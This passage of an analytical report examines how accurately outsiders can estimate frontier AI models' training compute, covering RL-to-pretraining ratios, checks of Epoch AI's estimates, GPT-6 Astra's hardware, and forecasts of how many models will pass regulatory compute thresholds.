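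thezvi also passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected the loss figures for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to split text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model with a loss of 0.91 would score about 0.96 without having become any worse. At the earlier rate of decline, the loss would take more than two years to fall by that much. An uncorrected change would therefore make the decline after GPT-4 look slower than it was, and METR's factor of seven would be too high. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026, because OpenAI had switched tokenizers well before then.

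The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since the set of held-out code is small. The small set is less of a problem than it would be if the models were tested on different texts, because an unusually hard passage raises every model's score. It would be a more serious problem if the newer models had been trained on close copies of the test code, and outsiders can't check whether they were.

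Log-perplexity could become less reliable if developers adopt it as a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support Pachocki's plan on balance but warn that companies could game it. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. Subtler tricks might involve an unusual tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token, and it might be unclear whether such a change was cheating. They think technical auditors would have to read the training code and inspect the data. Auditors with that access could also determine the training compute.

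Some supporters like perplexity because it isn't a measure of compute. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thinks it is a better basis for limits because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on FLOP would miss.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Outsiders could then see how much of the fall in 2026 came from larger runs. Even relative figures, like those in the GPT-4 report, would help. If OpenAI published them for these 13 models, outsiders could use a reliable estimate for any one model to calculate the pre-training compute of the other twelve.

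## How large are the errors in outside estimates, and will they grow?

An outside estimate of a recent model's training compute has two main parts, pre-training compute and reinforcement learning (RL) compute. The error in the total depends on how uncertain each part is and how large RL is compared with pre-training. Outsiders have rarely been able to check an estimate against a developer's records, so most of the evidence about accuracy comes from calculation and tests on well-documented models.

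### An error budget

If P is pre-training compute and r is RL compute divided by pre-training compute, then:

total compute = P × (1 + r)

This ignores fine-tuning, which is usually small. If r is 0.1, the total is 1.1P, and if r is 1, the total is 2P. For an outsider who knows only that r is between those values, the highest possible total is about 1.8 times the lowest. If r could be as high as 10, the total could reach 11P, which is 10 times the lowest. Published values of r include almost 0 for Phi-4-reasoning and about 1 for Grok 4, and Cursor has reported a ratio above 1 for its coding model Composer 1.5.

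To combine this with the error in P, suppose that each range is a 90% interval, that the two errors are independent, and that both are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Then the squares of their logarithms add up:

(log of total error)² = (log of error in P)² + (log of error in 1 + r)²

Measured from the middle of its range, 1 + r is uncertain by a factor of 1.35 in either direction when r is between 0.1 and 1, and by 3.2 when r is between 0.1 and 10. The total error is then:

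| Error in P, either way | If r is between 0.1 and 1 | If r is between 0.1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Factor of 3 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Factor of 10 | 10.2 | 13 |

If the estimate of P could be off by a factor of 3, RL adds almost nothing to the error as long as it used no more compute than pre-training. If r could be as high as 10, RL and pre-training contribute about equally. RL is the main source of error only when outsiders know P to better than a factor of 3, as they do for an open-weight model with a published token count, and RL could have used several times as much compute as pre-training. For a closed model whose pre-training compute is uncertain by a factor of 10, secrecy about pre-training causes most of the error in both columns.

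The errors may not be independent. An outsider who overestimates utilisation for both stages will overestimate both parts. In the worst case the two factors multiply, and a threefold error in P becomes a 9.5-fold error in the total.

A mistake about r also matters more when r is large, and it matters more in one direction than in the other:

| Best guess for r | How many times larger r must be to triple the total | Most by which the total can be too high |
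|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 5 | 2 times |
| 10 | 3.2 | 11 times |

Someone who assumes that RL used as much compute as pre-training can't overestimate the total by more than a factor of 2, even if there was no RL. But they could underestimate it by much more. All of these figures reflect uncertainty about how much compute was used. Disagreement about what to count adds to that uncertainty, and it made an elevenfold difference for the hypothetical distilled model discussed earlier.

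### How have past estimates turned out?

Few outside estimates have been checked against later evidence from a company, and only the first comparison below directly tests a FLOP estimate against detailed records.

| Epoch AI's estimate | Evidence from a company | Error |
|---|---|---|
| RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero: 6e23 FLOP | Chip-hours that allow at most 7.2e22 FLOP | At least 8 times too high, probably around 50 |
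| GPT-4: 2.1e25 FLOP | A comparison by Inflection AI that implies at least 2.5e25 FLOP | At least 1.2 times too low, if the comparison is right |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 3.6e25 FLOP | "A few $10M's" to train | None visible |
| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025: $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion in its prospectus | 7% too low |

If Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, as Inflection AI said, and at least 1.0e25 FLOP, as Epoch AI assumes, then GPT-4 used at least 2.5e25 FLOP. This check is weak because Inflection AI, a competitor of OpenAI, may have taken its figure for GPT-4 from outside estimates, which would make the check circular. The Claude check is loose because a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars is compatible with about 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. The Anthropic check is the most reassuring, but it concerns a company's total spending rather than a single model. One large overestimate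 and two small underestimates are too few to reveal a general bias.

Epoch AI's revisions of its own compute figures could be another source of evidence, but a researcher would have to compare saved copies of its model database to find out how often the figures moved and in which direction. The database's *Changelog* covers changes to the documentation and the presentation of the data, such as the June 2024 decision to define confidence grades as 90% intervals, but doesn't list changes to individual compute figures.

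Some of Epoch AI's published estimates changed during 2025. Its mid-2025 list gave no compute figure for o3, but in September it wrote that o3 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, a threshold of about 6.3e25 FLOP. Over the same months, its figure for Llama 4 Behemoth rose from 5.2e25 FLOP to more than 6.3e25, at least 1.2 times the earlier figure.

The estimate for GPT-4.5 changed the most. The mid-2025 list puts its training compute at 6.4e25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. In September, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, whose cost it put at around $500 million. If a dollar bought as much compute for GPT-4.5 as it did for Grok 4, GPT-4.5 used several times the listed amount. Epoch AI didn't present this as a revision, and OpenAI has never published a figure that would show which estimate is closer.

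The cases that outsiders can check probably make the methods look more accurate than they are. Most of them involve open-weight models, for which outsiders usually know the parameter and token counts. Even for the open-weight R1-Zero, the estimate was badly wrong, mainly because DeepSeek's first paper had left out one setting. Developers of closed models leave out nearly everything, so outsiders have to guess the parameter and token counts, as well as how sparse the model is.

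### Hiding the data on purpose

Researchers can test their estimates without further disclosure from developers by hiding some of the data on well-documented models and measuring how far off the estimates are. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested estimates of the carbon emissions from training models hosted on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in this way. Their method multiplies a model's training compute by the energy used per operation, the overheads of the run and the data center, and the carbon intensity of the local electricity.

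They randomly selected 70% of the models with good records, masked part of each record, and re-estimated the emissions:

| What they left visible | Models | Median error | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, chip family, local electricity | 312 | 57% | 120% |
| Parameter count, chip family, local electricity | 123 | 99% | 192% |

These errors are percentages of the true value, so they are not directly comparable with the factors that Epoch AI uses for its grades. An estimate that is 120% too high is 2.2 times the true value. The error of an underestimate can never exceed 100%, so a very bad underestimate can be hard to spot: an estimate of one hundredth of the true value has an error of only 99%. Wang and colleagues summarise the bottom row as 90% of estimates falling within about a factor of two, but an error of 192% on the high side is a factor of 2.9.

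The bottom row is similar to the situation of someone who has downloaded a model's weights but doesn't know how much text it was trained on. Without the compute figure, the median error rose from 57% to 99%, although the comparison is rough because the two rows cover different numbers of models. Much of the 57% comes from converting compute into emissions, a step that FLOP estimates don't require. Wang and colleagues also calibrated their method on the same group of well-documented models that supplied the test cases, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

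In a separate test, they compared their estimates with the emissions that developers had disclosed for 292 models. They estimated 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, and the disclosed figure was 8,930. They estimated 1,010 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the disclosed figure was 1,900. Even after they removed unreliable disclosures and the most extreme errors, 18% of the estimates were off by more than a factor of 3.

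Their finding that uncertainty about compute causes 66% of the variance in emissions estimates mostly restates their assumptions. They assumed errors of 30% for compute, 20% for hardware and overheads, and 10% for electricity. The squares of those errors make up 64%, 29% and 7% of the total, almost exactly the shares they report.

Someone could run the same kind of experiment on FLOP by hiding the details that closed developers withhold and asking experienced estimators to infer them. Test cases that resemble the closed models of 2026 would be difficult to find, because almost no developer has documented a very large RL run.

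### Did GPT-6 use more compute than GPT-4.5?

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and much more than GPT-5. It reasoned that companies had improved their models with little extra compute by scaling up post-training while that was still a small part of the total. Once post-training became a large part, further gains would require more total compute. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips, including those at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI added that a shortage of good pre-training data or RL tasks could make its forecast wrong, and that "training compute" was becoming hard to define.

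OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later and said it came from the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If "largest" means the most compute, the run used more than GPT-4.5, which is also an OpenAI model, and the forecast came true. If it refers only to the number of chips, an outsider also needs to know how long the run lasted to check the forecast.

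It would not have had to last very long. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Nvidia's chief executive named the hardware as Grace Blackwell NVLink72, a system that puts 72 GPUs in a rack. Each GPU has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5e15 operations per second. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform:

100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds = 6.5e24 FLOP per day

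Hardware evidence suggested that GPT-4.5 was trained with 1.3e26 to 4.0e26 FLOP. Astra's run would have passed the upper figure after 62 days, and large pre-training runs usually last about three months or more. The forecast therefore very probably came true, unless GPT-4.5 gained a lot from 8-bit training and Astra did not.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much more training compute Astra used than GPT-4.5. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. With 100,000 GPUs at 30 to 50% utilisation, that training time would imply 5.8e26 to 1.3e27 FLOP. But the article names no source for the training time, and the cost doesn't independently support it, because it is what the GPUs would cost for that long at the article's assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour.

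The chip count may also cover only part of the training. 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* that Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said the 100,000 GPUs were used for pre-training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't give the share of each. OpenAI also told reporters that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, so it is unclear whether an estimate should include their compute.

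PC Gamer's article applies the figure of 100,000 to server racks, but the figure must refer to individual GPUs. That many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. Infobae reports that each rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so together they would need 14 gigawatts, more than seven times the capacity of all the data centers OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The forecast was easy to meet, and outsiders can check it mainly because OpenAI chose to boast about the size of the run. They could not have checked a more precise forecast, such as one that GPT-6 would use five times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

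### Why trends are more reliable than single estimates

Errors that affect one model at a time partly cancel out in an average. If 25 estimates each have an independent error of up to a factor of 3, their average on a logarithmic scale is off by a factor of only about 1.25, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates.

Shared errors don't shrink in this way. Estimators use the same assumptions about utilisation for many models, compare several models with GPT-4, and fit benchmark curves to the same few models with known compute. If such an assumption makes every estimate twice as high as it should be, the average of 25 estimates is also twice as high as it should be. The estimated growth rate would still be right, because doubling the first and last estimates doesn't change the ratio between them.

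An error shared by all the estimates distorts the growth rate if it changes over time. Suppose that outsiders count only pre-training and find that it grows fivefold a year, while r, the ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute, rises from 0.01 to 1 over two years. The true total then grows about sevenfold a year. Leaving out RL would have made almost no difference to an estimate in 2024, but it makes estimates for later models increasingly too low. Adding more models to the chart wouldn't correct this.

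### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators want to know how many models will pass 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP, and two forecasts from spring 2025 give similar near-term numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, gave a median of 24 by the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 12 to 38. By the end of 2028, they expect 45 to 148 models above 1e26 FLOP and 103 to 306 above 1e25.

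Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest run from investment, chip performance and training time, then assumes that other models are spread below it as they have been in the past. Kumar and Manning start from all the compute used for AI, assume that 30 to 40% of it goes to training released models, and divide that among models of different sizes. Both teams took their historical data from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the database's compute figures are right.

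Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contained the actual count in every case. For 2023, their median was four models above 1e25 FLOP, which matched the database. This test is weaker than it seems because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years tested, and because the "actual" counts depend on outside estimates such as the one for GPT-4. For 2024 they predicted 23 models and Epoch AI had counted 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest run to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which comes from benchmark scores.

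Epoch AI's mid-2025 list shows how an error shared by all the estimates would change the number of models above a compute threshold. Of the 25 models with a compute figure above 1e25 FLOP, nine have figures below 2e25. If all the estimates were double the true values, those nine would fall below the threshold, leaving 16. At a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, the list has only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. If all the estimates were half the true values, Behemoth and GPT-4.5 would join them, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4 would be exactly at the threshold.

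Forecasts can tolerate the same error more easily because compute grows quickly. If training compute grows fivefold a year across the whole range of models, a shared error of a factor of 2 shifts the date when a given number of models are above the threshold by about five months. A factor of 3 shifts it by eight months, and a factor of 10 by 17 months. A government deciding how many staff to hire by 2028 could tolerate most of that, since the forecasters' scenarios already differ by more, but a developer or regulator that needs to know whether a particular model is above the threshold could not.

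Missing figures are a bigger problem for these forecasts than they were in 2025. Epoch AI argued then that the gaps had a fairly small effect, since extrapolating from all notable models gave 155 new ones in 2030 and extrapolating only from those with a compute estimate gave 140. But Costa's audit found no estimate for any of the closed 2026 models it examined. Those are among the models most likely to exceed 1e26 FLOP, so leaving them out can change the total only slightly but greatly reduce the count above that threshold. The missing estimates will also make it hard to tell in 2027 whether either forecast was right.

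### Is the error growing?

The strongest evidence that the errors are growing comes from reinforcement learning (RL) in post-training. When post-training used a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out changed the estimate by about 1%. If post-training compute had then grown tenfold every four months, the early pace that Epoch AI described, and pre-training compute had stayed constant, the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute would have risen from 0.01 to 1 in eight months and to 10 in a year. Growth has probably been slower, but an outsider can't assume that the ratio is still small.

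The usual substitutes for disclosure are also becoming less reliable. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to the compute of reasoning models, and the older curves relating scores to compute rely on ageing models whose compute is known. For many closed models, outsiders don't know the number of parameters, training tokens or chips, and their estimate of the parameter count alone could be wrong by a factor of 10.

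However, outsiders know more about hardware than they did when GPT-4 came out. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the compute used by five leading developers, with 90% intervals and every intermediate step. Its interval for OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 is only about a factor of 1.3 in either direction. Companies have also begun to advertise the very largest runs. Outsiders had to rely on second-hand reports about GPT-4's hardware, but for Astra, OpenAI disclosed the number of chips and the site, and Nvidia disclosed the type of chip.

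Hardware also limits how much compute can go into RL. If Astra's pre-training took 5.8e26 FLOP, an r of 10 would mean 5.8e27 FLOP of RL. At 20% utilisation, near the top of the usual assumptions for RL, that would have taken 8.6 months on about three quarters of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI added chips during 2026, but it also had to serve its users and run experiments. An r of 10 is much easier to reach when the base model is small, as it probably was for Composer 1.5.

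If r for a model like Astra can't be above 3 and P is known to within a factor of 3, the error budget gives a total error of a factor of about 3.6 in either direction, only slightly worse than Epoch AI's best grade. The error has therefore probably stayed about the same for the few giant runs whose developers reveal the hardware, but it has grown for other closed models, where a factor of 10 or more in either direction is realistic. That error could fall again if developers settled on a fairly stable ratio of RL to pre-training compute and one or two published it, because outsiders could then apply the ratio to similar models.
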